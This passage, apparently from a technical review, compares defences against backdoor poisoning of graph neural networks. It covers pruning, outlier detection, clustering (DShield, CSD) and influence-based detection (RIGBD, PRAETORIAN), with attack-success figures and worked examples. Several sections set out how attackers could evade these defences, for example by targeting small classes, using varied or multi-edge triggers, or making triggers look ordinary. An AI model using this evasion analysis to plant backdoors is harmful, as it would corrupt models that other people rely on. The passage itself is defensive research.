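| GB-FGSM | 97.3 → 2.5 | 99.7 → 0.7 | 100 → 0 | 82.9 → 35.7 |
| TRAP | 19.9 → 13.4 | 48.3 → 45.8 | 19.4 → 5.6 | 6.9 → 0.4 |
| GCBA (clean-label) | 81.7 → 1.1 | 78.9 → 1.9 | 60.5 → 1.7 | 26.8 → 0 |
| PerCBA (clean-label) | 84.9 → 3.4 | 100 → 8.1 | 7.1 → 0 | 18.1 → 0 |

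The DPGBA results on Cora and PubMed show the advantage of looking at labels, because DPGBA's triggers have ordinary features but attach to nodes with the wrong labels. Prune raised the success rate of EBA, a feature trigger, from 71.8% to 100% on Cora. This supports the earlier suspicion that deleting clean edges can strengthen a feature trigger.

Two of the high figures on PubMed, SBA's 36% and TRAP's 46%, are less worrying than they look because they may mostly reflect the effect of the triggers on any model. In a related test on PubMed, a model trained on a graph with no triggers still assigned about 40% of triggered nodes to the target class. TRAP was also a weak attack to begin with. GB-FGSM on OGB-arxiv is better evidence of a real failure, especially since its ASR was also 32% with a different type of GNN.

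DShield usually lowered clean accuracy by less than four percentage points, but by 6.3 points under the DPGBA attack on Cora. Yu and colleagues attribute such losses to edges between poisoned and clean nodes, which let the final penalty affect the clean nodes too. Wrongly flagging clean nodes could also lower accuracy.

Running time is a smaller obstacle. Against UGBA, DShield took 64 seconds on Cora and about 20 minutes on OGB-arxiv, while Prune took less than four seconds on either graph. A faster implementation of the clustering and compression steps cut DShield's times to 18 seconds and three minutes.

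### Attackers who know about DShield

Yu and colleagues also designed five adaptive attacks. Three combined two existing attacks with different target classes. The other two, AdaDA and AdaCA, were designed to make poisoned nodes resemble honest ones, either in the model trained without labels or after UMAP. DShield kept the ASR of all five below 9% on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. On PubMed, one combined attack succeeded on 13.4% of nodes and AdaDA on 32.6%. AdaDA's 32.6% was still below the 40.2% ASR of its triggers on a model trained without them.

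The paper argues that an attacker cannot evade DShield because the defender trains new models after the attacker has finished, so the attacker never sees the models DShield will use. This argument is weak because attackers in this field already test their triggers on a substitute model, and those triggers usually work on the defender's model too. The measured results are better evidence, although they cover only two direct attempts to evade DShield. AdaDA also reduced clean accuracy under DShield on Cora from 84.1% to 76.9%, so an attacker might do damage even when the backdoor fails.

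### When poisoned nodes outnumber honest ones

DShield remained stable on Cora when the number of poisoned nodes varied from 5 to 30, but these tests probably never broke the honest-majority assumption for dirty-label attacks. The paper lists 541 labelled nodes in Cora, an average of 77 per class. If 30 poisoned nodes were added to a class of that size, they would make up 28% of it. If only 10% of Cora's nodes had labels, as stated elsewhere in the paper, the share would be about 44%.

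An attacker can more easily raise the poisoned share of a class above 50% by targeting a small class. On OGB-arxiv, the average class has about 730 labelled nodes, and the experiments used 160 poisoned ones. In a class with fewer than 160 clean labelled nodes, the poisoned nodes would be the majority, and DShield could classify them as normal and flag the clean ones as suspicious. The main experiments always used the same target class, so they do not test this case.

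Whether a small target class is realistic depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants a fraudulent account to pass as legitimate targets the legitimate class, which is usually large, while one who wants a competitor's account flagged as fraud targets a much smaller class.

### Honest subgroups

Clean classes can also contain distinct subgroups. If 60 labelled papers in a class are about one topic and 40 are about another, DShield may keep the 60 and flag the 40. Its search for the target class should return the 40 to the training set if their score is similar to those in other classes, but not if they are unusually far from the rest. A class with three separate subgroups of similar size may contain no cluster large enough to count as clean. Similarly, if one node type contains two very different groups, such as individual and company accounts, CSD would cut every edge of the smaller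 group.

The retraining check that Chen and colleagues proposed for images in 2018 could help here. When a subgroup is left out of training, the model should often predict the listed label for its nodes if they are legitimate, but not if they are dirty-label poison. However, DPGBA's triggers can make even a model trained on clean data predict the attacker's label, so some poisoned nodes would pass the check. Clean-label poison would also tend to pass, because its labels are correct.

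### Triggers with neither trace

Varied triggers should hurt CSD and SimGuard more than DShield, since only the first two require triggers to resemble each other. This is an inference, because no adaptive test of DShield mixed different kinds of trigger within one target class.

DShield is more likely to be weak against clean-label attacks that add nodes, such as the versions of UGBA and DPGBA that Yang, Tang and colleagues built. The correct label should prevent semantic drift, and the poisoned node has no altered features for the model to over-emphasise. The added neighbour might still disturb one of the two matrices, but Yu and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

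## Trade-offs between pruning, outlier detection and clustering

Pruning compares a trigger node with its neighbour, outlier detection compares it with the data as a whole, and clustering compares it with the other triggers. One method can therefore detect a trigger that another misses.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose every node has two features. Honest nodes of one class lie around the centre (1, 0) and those of the other class around (0, 1). A poisoned node has the features (1, 0). Pruning deletes an edge if the cosine similarity of its two nodes is below 0.3. Outlier detection deletes a node if it lies more than 1 from the nearest class centre, a simple stand-in for reconstruction error. Four different nodes might be attached to the poisoned node:

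- **Trigger (0, 1).** Its cosine with the poisoned node is 0, so pruning cuts the edge. It lies exactly on a class centre, so outlier detection keeps it.
- **Trigger (10, 1).** Its cosine is $10/\sqrt{101}\approx 0.995$, so pruning keeps it. It lies $\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\approx 9.06$ from the nearest centre, so outlier detection deletes it.
- **Trigger (0.9, 0.1).** Its cosine is 0.994 and its distance 0.14, so it passes both tests.
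- **Honest neighbour (0.1, 0.9).** Its cosine is 0.11, so pruning wrongly cuts the edge. Its distance is 0.14, so outlier detection keeps it.

A cutoff of 0.05 would remove the first trigger and keep the honest neighbour, but an attacker could give the trigger the same features as that neighbour, (0.1, 0.9), and then no cutoff could separate them. Catching the third trigger would require a cutoff above 0.994, which would also cut off an honest neighbour at (0.8, 0.2), whose cosine similarity is 0.97.

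Clustering is of little use for detecting a trigger until the trigger repeats. Twenty copies of any of the three triggers produce identical points, but whether a defence detects them depends on the kind of clustering it uses.

SimGuard's first stage looks for dense groups, so it would easily find twenty copies of (10, 1), which have no honest nodes near them. The other two stacks lie among honest nodes. With only two features, honest nodes are so crowded that the first stage would put the copies in a larger cluster with them, and that cluster would look harmless because its nodes have varied numbers of edges. With hundreds of features, honest nodes rarely coincide, so the same stacks would probably stand out.

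CSD splits the nodes into two clusters and measures the gap between them. Suppose each class has 500 honest nodes with a root-mean-square distance of 0.14 from their centre. Twenty copies of (10, 1) form their own cluster, with a separation ratio $R$ of about 13, and CSD correctly cuts them off. With six copies or fewer, the best split no longer isolates them. At six, $R$ is only about 1.3, so CSD changes nothing.

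For the other two triggers, CSD misses the triggers and also cuts clean edges. K-means separates the two clean classes, which gives $R\approx 1.41/0.28\approx 5$, well above the cutoff of 2, so CSD treats the smaller cluster as triggers. The twenty copies make their own cluster larger, 520 nodes against 500, so CSD cuts every edge of the other class. This mistake is less likely in real data, where classes overlap much more than these two.

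### Assumptions, settings and costs

The table compares the three approaches in their usual forms.

| | Pruning | Outlier detection | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that | trigger edges join unlike nodes and honest edges join similar ones | triggers are unlike most of the data | triggers, or the nodes carrying them, differ as a group from honest nodes |
| The defender sets | a similarity cutoff | an autoencoder and the share of nodes to delete | the number of clusters or a minimum group size, and a test for suspicious groups |
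| Computation | one comparison per edge | training an autoencoder, which in some designs rebuilds every pair of nodes | from a few passes over the nodes to a comparison of every pair |
| Honest data lost on a clean graph | about 10% of edges | about 3% of nodes | often none, but sometimes a whole honest group |
| Triggers that pass | those similar to their neighbours, and many feature triggers | those with ordinary features | those that are few, varied or well mixed with honest nodes |

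Pruning and outlier detection remove a predictable amount of clean data because the defender chooses how much to delete. Clustering has no such limit, so CSD may leave a clean graph unchanged or disconnect almost half the nodes of one type, and the defender cannot tell which before running it.

Heterogeneous graphs also change how much compute a defense needs. Pruning takes little compute only if the graph it examines is sparse. To compare nodes of the same type, a defender can link them through a metapath, a fixed sequence of node types. For example, paper–author–paper links papers that share an author. Some metapaths link almost all nodes of a type to each other. In the version of the academic network ACM that Chen and colleagues used, 3,025 papers have 255,619 links to 1,902 terms, or about 85 per paper. Linking papers that share a term could produce up to 4.6 million pairs, while the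 original graph has only 9,949 paper–author edges. When Chen and colleagues tried to run their attack along this path, a single A100 GPU ran out of memory.

### Why most flagged nodes are honest

Triggers are rare, so even an accurate test can flag mostly honest nodes. Suppose a graph has $n$ nodes, of which $m$ are triggers, and a test finds a share $t$ of the triggers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest nodes. Its precision, the share of flagged nodes that are triggers, is

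$$\frac{tm}{tm+f(n-m)}.$$

In a graph with 100,000 nodes, 500 of them triggers, a test with a 95% detection rate and a 3% false alarm rate flags 475 triggers and 2,985 clean nodes. Its precision is 475/3,460, or about 14%. For half the flagged nodes to be triggers, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.5%.

As with OD on PubMed, a fixed 3% cutoff limits precision. Even a perfect ranking of the nodes would give a precision of only 17% here.

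Low precision matters less if the defender deletes the flagged nodes, since the 2,985 honest nodes wrongly flagged are 3% of all honest nodes. It matters much more if someone has to review the flagged nodes, because checking all 3,460 at one minute each would take about 58 hours, and six out of seven would be honest.

Outlier detection wrongly flags unusual nodes scattered across many classes, while a clustering method such as CSD wrongly flags whole groups of nodes at once. A reviewer might recognise such a group as harmless after looking at ten of its members, but an automatic defence would remove the entire group.

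### The case for clustering on heterogeneous graphs

Gao and colleagues make five claims in favour of CSD over pruning and outlier detection, and these are not equally strong.

The first objection to pruning is that cosine similarity misjudges legitimate neighbours of different types. This is clearly true of some graphs. In Chen and colleagues' version of DBLP, an author has 334 features, a paper 4,231 and a term 50, so the cosine between an author and a paper is undefined. In IMDB, films, directors and actors all have 3,066 features, so the cosine can be calculated, but a director may still have little in common with their own films. Comparing films with films along a metapath avoids the problem, but the defender has to choose the path. The objection therefore applies to pruning the original edges, not to every use of similarity.

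Gao and colleagues also point out that two nodes can have a high cosine similarity and still be far apart, as with the trigger (10, 1). But this is equally true of graphs with one type of node, and an outlier detector that measures distance catches the trigger without any clustering.

The third claim is that outlier detection needs a threshold, and therefore a guess at the contamination rate. This objection is stronger than the paper suggests, because the rate differs greatly between node types. Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the nodes to be classified. In IMDB, they poisoned about 214 films by adding fake directors as triggers to a graph with only 2,081 real directors. If each poisoned film had one trigger, at least 9% of the directors in the poisoned graph were fake. In DBLP the triggers were papers, and the same calculation gives 1.4%. A defender who deleted 3% of each type would delete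 more papers than there were fake ones, but at most a third of the fake directors.

The computation needed to train an autoencoder for each node type is a weaker objection. ACM and IMDB have three types, DBLP has four, and the largest graph has about 26,000 nodes. Gao and colleagues give no running times, but autoencoders for graphs of this size should train quickly if they rebuild only the features. CSD's first step, principal component analysis, is closely related because a linear autoencoder trained to minimise squared error learns the same compression.

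Outlier detection leaves the poisoned nodes' labels uncorrected, which is the final objection to it. This is no reason to prefer clustering, because a defender can correct labels after finding triggers by any method.

### The hidden settings of clustering

CSD runs without clean data or a stated contamination rate, but the defender must still choose the number of dimensions to keep, the number of clusters, the cutoff for $R$ and the number of neighbours that vote on a new label. Gao and colleagues take the cutoff from earlier work on measuring cluster separation, but do not fix the number of dimensions or the number of voting neighbours.

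The number of dimensions has a large effect. Suppose the honest nodes vary with standard deviation $s$ in each of the $d$ dimensions kept, so that their cluster has a radius of $s\sqrt d$. If k-means isolates a stack of identical triggers at distance $D$ from the honest centre, then

$$R=\frac{D}{s\sqrt d},$$

and CSD flags the stack only if $D>2s\sqrt d$. With two dimensions the triggers must lie at least 2.8 standard deviations away. With ten they must lie 6.3 away, and with 50 they must lie 14 away. A defender who keeps more dimensions to avoid losing information therefore also makes the test less sensitive. Keeping very few has its own risk, because principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the nodes vary most, and a small group of triggers may differ in a direction that it discards.

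Outlier detection has nearly the opposite weakness. It relies on reconstruction error, which measures the information lost in compression, while CSD clusters the information that remains. If there are enough triggers to create a major direction of variation, an autoencoder may learn to reproduce them with little error, making them hard to detect as outliers, but CSD is more likely to find them. With few triggers, the autoencoder will probably reproduce them badly, and CSD may discard the one direction in which they differ from clean data.

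The contamination rate also affects CSD indirectly. With one trigger added per poisoned node, the rule given earlier implies that k-means would isolate the triggers only if they lay about 2.5 standard deviations from the honest directors in IMDB and about 6.7 from the honest papers in DBLP.

### Measurements for all three defences

Gao and colleagues tested their attack, HeteroHBA, on three GNNs built for heterogeneous graphs: HAN, HGT and SimpleHGN. For Prune, they deleted a small fraction of the least similar edges, and for outlier detection (OD), a small fraction of the nodes with the highest reconstruction errors. Averaged over the three models, the attack success rate on ACM was 98% with no defence, 98% with CSD, 89% with OD and 89% with Prune. In the same order, the rates were 98%, 98%, 99% and 95% on DBLP, and 96%, 88%, 71% and 81% on IMDB.

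None of the defences brought the ASR near the 33% expected by chance. Their ranking was the reverse of the one expected from the argument for clustering. CSD was the least effective on ACM and IMDB, and the second least effective on DBLP, where the ASR with OD was one point higher.

The comparison is unequal because CSD probably deleted nothing on ACM and DBLP, whereas OD and Prune always delete something. A fairer test would set each defence to remove the same amount of clean data and then compare the attack success rate (ASR).

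CSD looks much better against UGBA and DPGBA, which Gao and colleagues adapted to heterogeneous graphs. Under CSD, neither attack succeeded on more than 20% of nodes on ACM or IMDB. The paper gives no results for these attacks without a defence, so it is uncertain how much CSD contributed. *HeteroBA* (Gao and Zhao, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, provides a rough baseline for UGBA. With HGT and SimpleHGN on ACM, UGBA succeeded on 95–100% of nodes with no defence, compared with at most 10% under CSD in the later paper. On IMDB, it succeeded on 51–96% with no defence and 7–20% under CSD. These large differences suggest that CSD finds UGBA's triggers on both graphs.

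The results on DBLP show that the baseline is only approximate. With the same two models, UGBA's ASR was 3–18% without a defence in the earlier paper and 39–63% under CSD in the later one. CSD is unlikely to have strengthened the attack that much, so the two papers probably adapted UGBA differently. The ASR of a feature trigger on DBLP without a defence also differed, at 90–95% in the earlier paper and 11–53% in the later one.

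Some attacks are also weak on heterogeneous graphs even without a defense. With HAN on the ACM dataset, Gao and Zhao found that UGBA succeeded on about 98% of nodes for one target class but only 5–7% for the other two, so a low ASR under CSD may not be evidence that the defense works for those two classes. Chen and colleagues compared five standard attacks with a budget of 1% of the training graph's nodes and edges. The average ASR was 66% on ordinary graphs and 44% on heterogeneous ones.

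The best evidence that clustering can find triggers that outlier detection would miss comes from a variant of HeteroHBA that uses an autoencoder instead of feature matching to keep its triggers looking ordinary. Under CSD, its ASR was still 98–100% on ACM, but only 14–73% on DBLP and 13–27% on IMDB. Results on DBLP varied widely between runs. In one case the average was 37% with a standard deviation of 55 points, which is what three runs would give if the attack succeeded completely once and failed twice. CSD's fixed cutoff could cause this pattern if $R$ was above 2 in some runs and below it in others. However, there are no results for this variant without a defense, so it may simply be a less reliable attack.

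The accuracy figures should also be read with caution. Prune reduced clean accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points, and OD by at most 2.2. But with OD, HGT on IMDB apparently became 10.6 points more accurate than a model trained on clean data. Without any defence, SimpleHGN on IMDB reportedly gained 24.7 points. Adding this gain to the model's stated accuracy of 79.1% would give 103.8%, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong or refer to a different reference model.

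### When heavier pruning damages the model first

Outlier detection and clustering have almost nothing to find in a training graph poisoned by HGBA, Chen and colleagues' own attack. Its trigger is a new connection to one existing, legitimate node, so there are no added nodes with odd features and no group of copies. An autoencoder that also reconstructs edges might flag this node for its many new connections, but Chen and colleagues tested neither outlier detection nor clustering.

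Prune, Prune+LD (which also discards labels) and E-SAGE, the explanation method mentioned earlier, all had an advantage in these tests that no real defender would have, because they compared nodes along the same metapath that the attacker had used. Accuracy here is micro-F1, which equals ordinary accuracy for single-label classification.

On ACM, Prune left accuracy at 89% and the ASR at 91%, slightly above the 90% without a defence. Prune+LD lowered accuracy to 67%, while the ASR rose to 93%. On DBLP, Prune reduced the ASR from 93% to 77% and accuracy from 89% to 79%. Prune+LD lowered accuracy to 66% and raised the ASR to 98%. On both graphs, Prune+LD made the model much less accurate without weakening the backdoor.

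Discarding labels may have strengthened the backdoor by removing a larger share of the honest labels than of the poisoned ones. If the trigger connects nodes that look alike, pruning keeps the connection and the poisoned nodes' false labels, but discards the true labels of many honest nodes. False labels then make up more of the training labels.

The results differed on IMDB, where Prune halved the ASR, from 89% to 44%, and lowered accuracy from 59% to 54%. Prune+LD reduced the ASR further, to 31%, but accuracy fell to 39%. E-SAGE performed similarly to Prune on all three graphs, with an ASR of 42% and an accuracy of 52% on IMDB. A defender might accept Prune's five-point loss of accuracy on IMDB, but would be unlikely to accept the loss of nearly twenty points with Prune+LD.

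Under Prune+LD, macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, fell to 57% on ACM and 56% on DBLP, about ten points below micro-F1. The two measures were almost equal without a defence, so Prune+LD must have harmed performance on some classes much more than on others.

Pruning along metapaths can be especially destructive because each metapath connection consists of several edges. To separate two authors who published at the same conference, the defence must delete real edges between authors, papers and the conference, which honest nodes also use. Because DBLP has only 20 conferences, many authors share each of these connections. This may explain why Prune alone did so much more harm on DBLP than on ACM, although Chen and colleagues do not state the pruning cutoff, which could have differed between the graphs.

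### Combining the three

A defender could run all three tests and act on any flag. In the worked example, this would catch (0, 1) through pruning and (10, 1) through outlier detection, and perhaps repeated copies of (0.9, 0.1) through a method that detects dense groups. To pass every test, an attacker would need triggers that resemble their neighbours, look ordinary and differ from each other, which leaves fewer ways to make them effective.

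Acting on a flag from any one of the three tests produces more false alarms. Suppose each test finds 95% of the 500 triggers in the earlier base-rate example and wrongly flags 3% of honest nodes, and that the tests' errors are independent. Acting on any flag would find practically every trigger but also flag about 8,700 honest nodes, for a precision of 5%. Requiring all three flags would find 429 triggers with three false alarms, while requiring two would find 496 with about 260, a precision of 65%.

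The two-flag rule looks like the best compromise if the tests' errors are independent, but an attacker can choose triggers that break this assumption. Only pruning flags the trigger (0, 1), so the two-flag rule would miss it. False alarms are unlikely to be independent either, because an unusual honest node may be an outlier and also differ from its neighbours. Acting on any flag would then produce fewer false alarms than calculated, and requiring agreement would produce more.

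Even in a clean graph, deleting the least similar 10% of edges and, separately, 3% of nodes would remove about 15% of all edges, assuming the deleted nodes have an average number of connections. A defender can reduce this loss by giving each test a stricter cutoff, but would then miss more triggers. Pruning first would also change the edge counts that SimGuard checks, so it is safer to run every test on the original graph and combine the flags afterwards.

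Nobody in these studies of heterogeneous graphs tested all three defences together. HeteroHBA's average ASR on DBLP stayed above 90% against each defence separately, so there is little reason to expect the combination to stop it. The combination would also add little protection against HGBA, since only pruning examines the connections HGBA adds. Gao and colleagues mention that disturbing the edges noticeably weakened HeteroHBA, but they give no figures.

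## Detection by deleting edges and measuring influence

Pruning, outlier detection and clustering mostly judge nodes by what they look like. Another approach measures how a node affects the model's predictions. Whatever its features, a trigger has to change the prediction for the node it attaches to, so removing the trigger should reverse that change. RIGBD deletes edges and flags the nodes whose predictions change most. PRAETORIAN, which Yang, Tang and colleagues published in May 2026, hides the features of one node at a time and measures the effect on its neighbours. It combines this with a second score for triggers made of several matching nodes.

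### Deleting one edge at a time

In the simplest version, the defender trains an ordinary GNN on the poisoned graph so that it learns the backdoor, then deletes each edge in turn and records how much the predictions change. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who presented RIGBD at ICLR 2025, first tried this on OGB-arxiv with 565 DPGBA triggers. Deleting a trigger edge changed predictions much more than deleting a clean edge, even though DPGBA's triggers look ordinary.

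The method is slow on dense graphs. A two-layer GNN predicts a node's label from its two-step neighbourhood, which contains about $d^2$ nodes if each node has $d$ neighbours. The defender must repeat this prediction for each of the node's $d$ edges. On OGB-arxiv, the method took 42.6 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for ten rounds of RIGBD's random deletion.

Edge deletion also fails when two edges join a trigger to the poisoned node. If the defender deletes one, the other still activates the backdoor, so the prediction barely changes. When Zhang and colleagues tested such triggers on OGB-arxiv, deleting a trigger edge usually had about the same effect as deleting a clean one.

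### RIGBD: deleting many edges at random

RIGBD deletes many edges at once, which gives it a chance of removing all of a trigger's connections together:

1. Train a GNN on the poisoned graph and record its class probabilities $p_i$ for each labelled node $i$.
2. Delete every edge independently with probability $\beta$ and record the new probabilities $p_i^k$.
3. Restore the graph and repeat, for a total of $K$ rounds.
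4. Add up the changes for each node:

$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_i^k),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If a poisoned node's probabilities change from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) when it loses its trigger, the divergence is 2.85. A clean node that changes from (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.75, 0.18, 0.07) has a divergence below 0.01. With the default settings of $\beta=0.5$ and $K=20$, the poisoned node loses a one-edge trigger in about ten of the 20 rounds and scores about 29, while the clean node scores about 0.15.

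To choose a cutoff, RIGBD sorts the nodes by score and takes the label of the highest-scoring node as the target class. It then goes down the list until it reaches two nodes in a row with other labels, and flags every node above them. The defender doesn't need to know the contamination rate. On a clean graph, high-scoring nodes have mixed labels, so the search usually stops early. Training with RIGBD on six clean graphs lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. However, if a clean node from another class has the highest score, RIGBD picks the wrong target class and may stop before it reaches most of the poisoned nodes.

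### Why the detector leaves out a node's own features

Random deletion also affects clean nodes. In a GCN, a node with four neighbours gives its own features a weight of 0.20, but if it loses two neighbours that weight rises to 0.33. Its prediction could change for this reason alone. During detection, RIGBD therefore removes each node's link to itself:

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-\frac12}A\,\tilde D^{-\frac12}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right).$$

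This is the GCN rule with $A$ in place of $A+I$. The final classifier can use a node's own features again, since they matter for accuracy.

Taken literally, the published equation means that a model with two layers and no self-links passes information only along paths of exactly two edges. If a trigger is a single node with a single edge, the only such path from the poisoned node through the trigger leads back to the poisoned node, so the trigger's features never reach the prediction. Yet Zhang and colleagues report finding 84–99% of the nodes that UGBA poisoned with one-node triggers. Either the code differs from the equation or the extra edge itself affects the prediction.

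Because RIGBD leaves out a node's own features, it is also poorly suited to feature triggers. Deleting edges does not remove such a trigger, and the trigger reaches the detector only through paths that return to the node.

### What the theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues support the method with three theorems. They assume that a node's features come from a distribution that depends on its class, that the features are independent of each other, and that no value exceeds a bound $B$.

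The first theorem is that random edge deletion doesn't change a clean node's expected output from one layer, before the nonlinear function $\sigma$ is applied. Roughly, a random half of a node's neighbours has the same average features, in expectation, as all of them. The result doesn't automatically extend to the prediction of a two-layer network, because $\sigma$ is applied between the layers.

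An unchanged average is also not enough, since the score adds up the changes in individual rounds. The second theorem limits how far a clean node's output $h_i^k$ can stray in one round:

$$P\big(\lVert h_i^k-\mathbb E[h_i]\rVert_2\ge t\big)\le 2M\exp\left(-\frac{d_k\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\right).$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of neighbours the node has left, $M$ is the number of features, and $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. The proof also assumes that every node has the same number of neighbours.

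The bound correctly implies that predictions are steadier for nodes with more neighbours, but it is too loose to be useful on these graphs. OGB-arxiv has 128 features and an average of about 14 neighbours per node, of which about seven remain after deletion. If $\rho$, $B$ and $t$ are all 1, the right-hand side is about 249. A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. A node would need about 1,420 remaining neighbours for the bound to fall below 1.

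The third theorem states that a single trigger edge is deleted $K\beta$ times on average, which is ten times with the default settings. Experiments support the claim that a poisoned node's prediction changes much when this happens, but none of the theorems proves it.

### Triggers with several edges

If $m$ edges join a trigger to a poisoned node, they all disappear in the same round with probability $\beta^m$. The chance that this happens at least once in $K$ rounds is

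$$1-(1-\beta^m)^K.$$

For $\beta=0.5$ and $K=20$:

| Trigger edges | Chance in one round | Chance in 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 25% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 47.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.9% |

Random deletion therefore solves the problem for two edges but not for many. With five edges, RIGBD would never fully disconnect about half of the triggers. This calculation assumes that one remaining edge keeps the backdoor active. If losing some edges weakens the trigger, RIGBD should do better.

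In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, with $\beta=0.1$ and $K=2$, RIGBD found 17.4% of the nodes that DPGBA had poisoned on OGB-arxiv. This is close to the 19% that the formula predicts for one trigger edge and far from the 0.2% it predicts for three, so these triggers probably had one edge each. In a separate test with two edges, RIGBD still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to almost zero. Yang and colleagues found RIGBD much less effective in their experiments and suggest that redundant connections in dense triggers are the cause.

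A defender who suspects triggers with many edges can run more rounds or delete more edges. For a trigger with five edges, the chance that at least one round deletes all five rises to 95% with 95 rounds, or to 97.5% with the usual 20 rounds and a deletion probability of $\beta=0.7$ per edge. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, recall (the share of poisoned nodes found) rose as $\beta$ increased to 0.7, with no loss of precision, but fell slightly at 0.9.

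A safeguard in RIGBD probably causes that fall. If a node loses all its neighbours in a round, RIGBD restores them for that round, and at $\beta=0.9$ this happens often. If a poisoned node's only neighbour is its trigger, RIGBD restores the trigger every time, so it cannot detect the node this way at any setting.

### How many poisoned nodes RIGBD found

Zhang and colleagues tested six graphs with 40 to 565 poisoned nodes. The table gives recall and then precision for these nodes, as percentages. The Physics graph is a network of co-authors.

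| Graph | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.2 / 94.0 | 96.8 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| CiteSeer | 94.7 / 100 | 93.4 / 98.6 | 97.4 / 100 |
| PubMed | 82.0 / 90.5 | 88.7 / 96.6 | 85.0 / 91.0 |
| Physics | 86.2 / 91.8 | 96.0 / 98.4 | 96.8 / 99.2 |
| Flickr | 69.5 / 98.1 | 98.6 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 100 |
| OGB-arxiv | 84.9 / 90.3 | 95.6 / 96.3 | 90.5 / 93.9 |

The DPGBA column matters most because neither Prune nor OD stopped that attack in the same experiments. RIGBD reduced the ASR to 0.34% or less in all 18 cases, and clean accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of that of a model trained on the clean graph. The ASR measures detection less well than recall does here, because RIGBD also trains its final model to resist triggers that the search missed.

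On Cora, clean nodes with few neighbours scored far below poisoned nodes, although each deleted edge is a large part of their neighbourhood and could cause false alarms. In this test, which used UGBA and ten rounds, clean nodes with one to three neighbours scored 0.5 to 0.7 on average, while poisoned nodes scored 12.7. On every graph, nodes with one neighbour scored lower than those with two, probably because RIGBD always restores a node's only edge.

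The gap between clean and poisoned nodes was narrower on three small networks of web pages where connected nodes often belong to different classes. On Texas, the hardest of the three, clean nodes with few neighbours scored 0.7 to 1.5 and poisoned nodes 4.1. RIGBD found 80% of the nodes that DPGBA had poisoned there, with a precision of 70%. Measuring influence therefore depends less on homophily than pruning does, but it still depends on it somewhat, because losing a random half of a node's neighbours changes its input more when those neighbours differ widely from each other.

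### PRAETORIAN's two scores

Yang, Tang and colleagues base PRAETORIAN on the claim that an effective trigger must strongly influence the poisoned node. An attacker can get this influence from a few powerful nodes or from the combined effect of many nodes, and PRAETORIAN has one score for each case.

The external-influence score measures the power of individual nodes. PRAETORIAN trains a classifier on the poisoned graph, hides the features of node $i$, and compares the predictions for its neighbours before ($y_j$) and after ($\bar y_j$):

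$$S_{\text{ext}}(i)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(y_j\,\|\,\bar y_j)+\mathrm{JS}(y_j\,\|\,\bar y_j)\Big).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded variant of KL divergence. This score is high for the trigger node that influences the poisoned node, whereas RIGBD's score is high for the poisoned node itself.

The internal-correlation score looks for triggers whose nodes form a recognisable pattern. It uses a masked autoencoder, which learns to predict a node's hidden features from the surrounding graph. After training, PRAETORIAN hides each node in turn, obtains a prediction $x'_i$, and computes

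$$S_{\text{int}}(i)=\frac{1}{\big(1-\cos(x_i,x'_i)\big)^3}.$$

A prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the real features scores 8, and one with a similarity of 0.9 scores 1,000, so nodes that are easy to predict receive much higher scores.

### High error or low error?

OD flags nodes with a high reconstruction error, while PRAETORIAN treats a low error as suspicious. These criteria are compatible because the two errors measure different things.

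OD's autoencoder receives the node's own features, and its error is high when they don't fit the patterns common in the data. The masked autoencoder never receives the hidden node's features, so its error is low only when it can predict them from the surrounding nodes. The neighbours of an ordinary paper suggest its subject but not its exact words. But if the same few trigger nodes always occur together, the model can learn to predict one from the others.

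The measures also respond differently to large feature values. If a trigger has the features $10x$ and both models return $x$, OD's error is large, but the masked error, which uses cosine similarity, is zero. DPGBA's triggers have an ordinary error under OD, but their masked error was low enough on all four benchmark graphs for the internal score to detect nearly all of them.

CoGBD, which looks for nodes that fit their neighbourhood badly, may be compatible with PRAETORIAN, although it too seems to conflict with it. Nodes can differ from their neighbours and still be easy to predict from them. For example, if every trigger contains one node about beetles and one about bridges, each can be predicted exactly from the other even though they have little in common.

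More triggers should also affect the two errors differently. OD may miss a common trigger because its autoencoder learns to rebuild it, whereas the masked autoencoder gets better at predicting the trigger, which makes it easier to detect.

### From scores to flagged nodes

PRAETORIAN runs the detection separately with each score. It then weights each score by the number of poisoned nodes it found times the number of trigger nodes, and adds the two weighted scores. On PubMed, these weights reduced the ASR to 0.9% for SBA and 2.2% for DPGBA, compared with 8.2% and 9.6% with equal weights. However, a score that flags more nodes gets a larger weight, so one that produces many false alarms could dominate.

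PRAETORIAN then spreads the combined scores along the edges, so a labelled node attached to a trigger also receives a high score. It sorts the labelled nodes by score, finds the largest gap within the top 10%, and places the cutoff there. Unlike SimGuard, it first tests whether the scores form two separate groups and flags nothing if they don't.

PRAETORIAN ignores nodes above the gap unless at least five of them share a label. If only one label meets this threshold, it becomes the target class, and the search continues down the list for more nodes with that label. Finally, PRAETORIAN searches around the flagged nodes for the triggers. An attacker who poisoned only four nodes would stay below the threshold, but the smallest attack in the tests used ten, so it is unclear whether four are enough to create a working backdoor.

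### Results for PRAETORIAN

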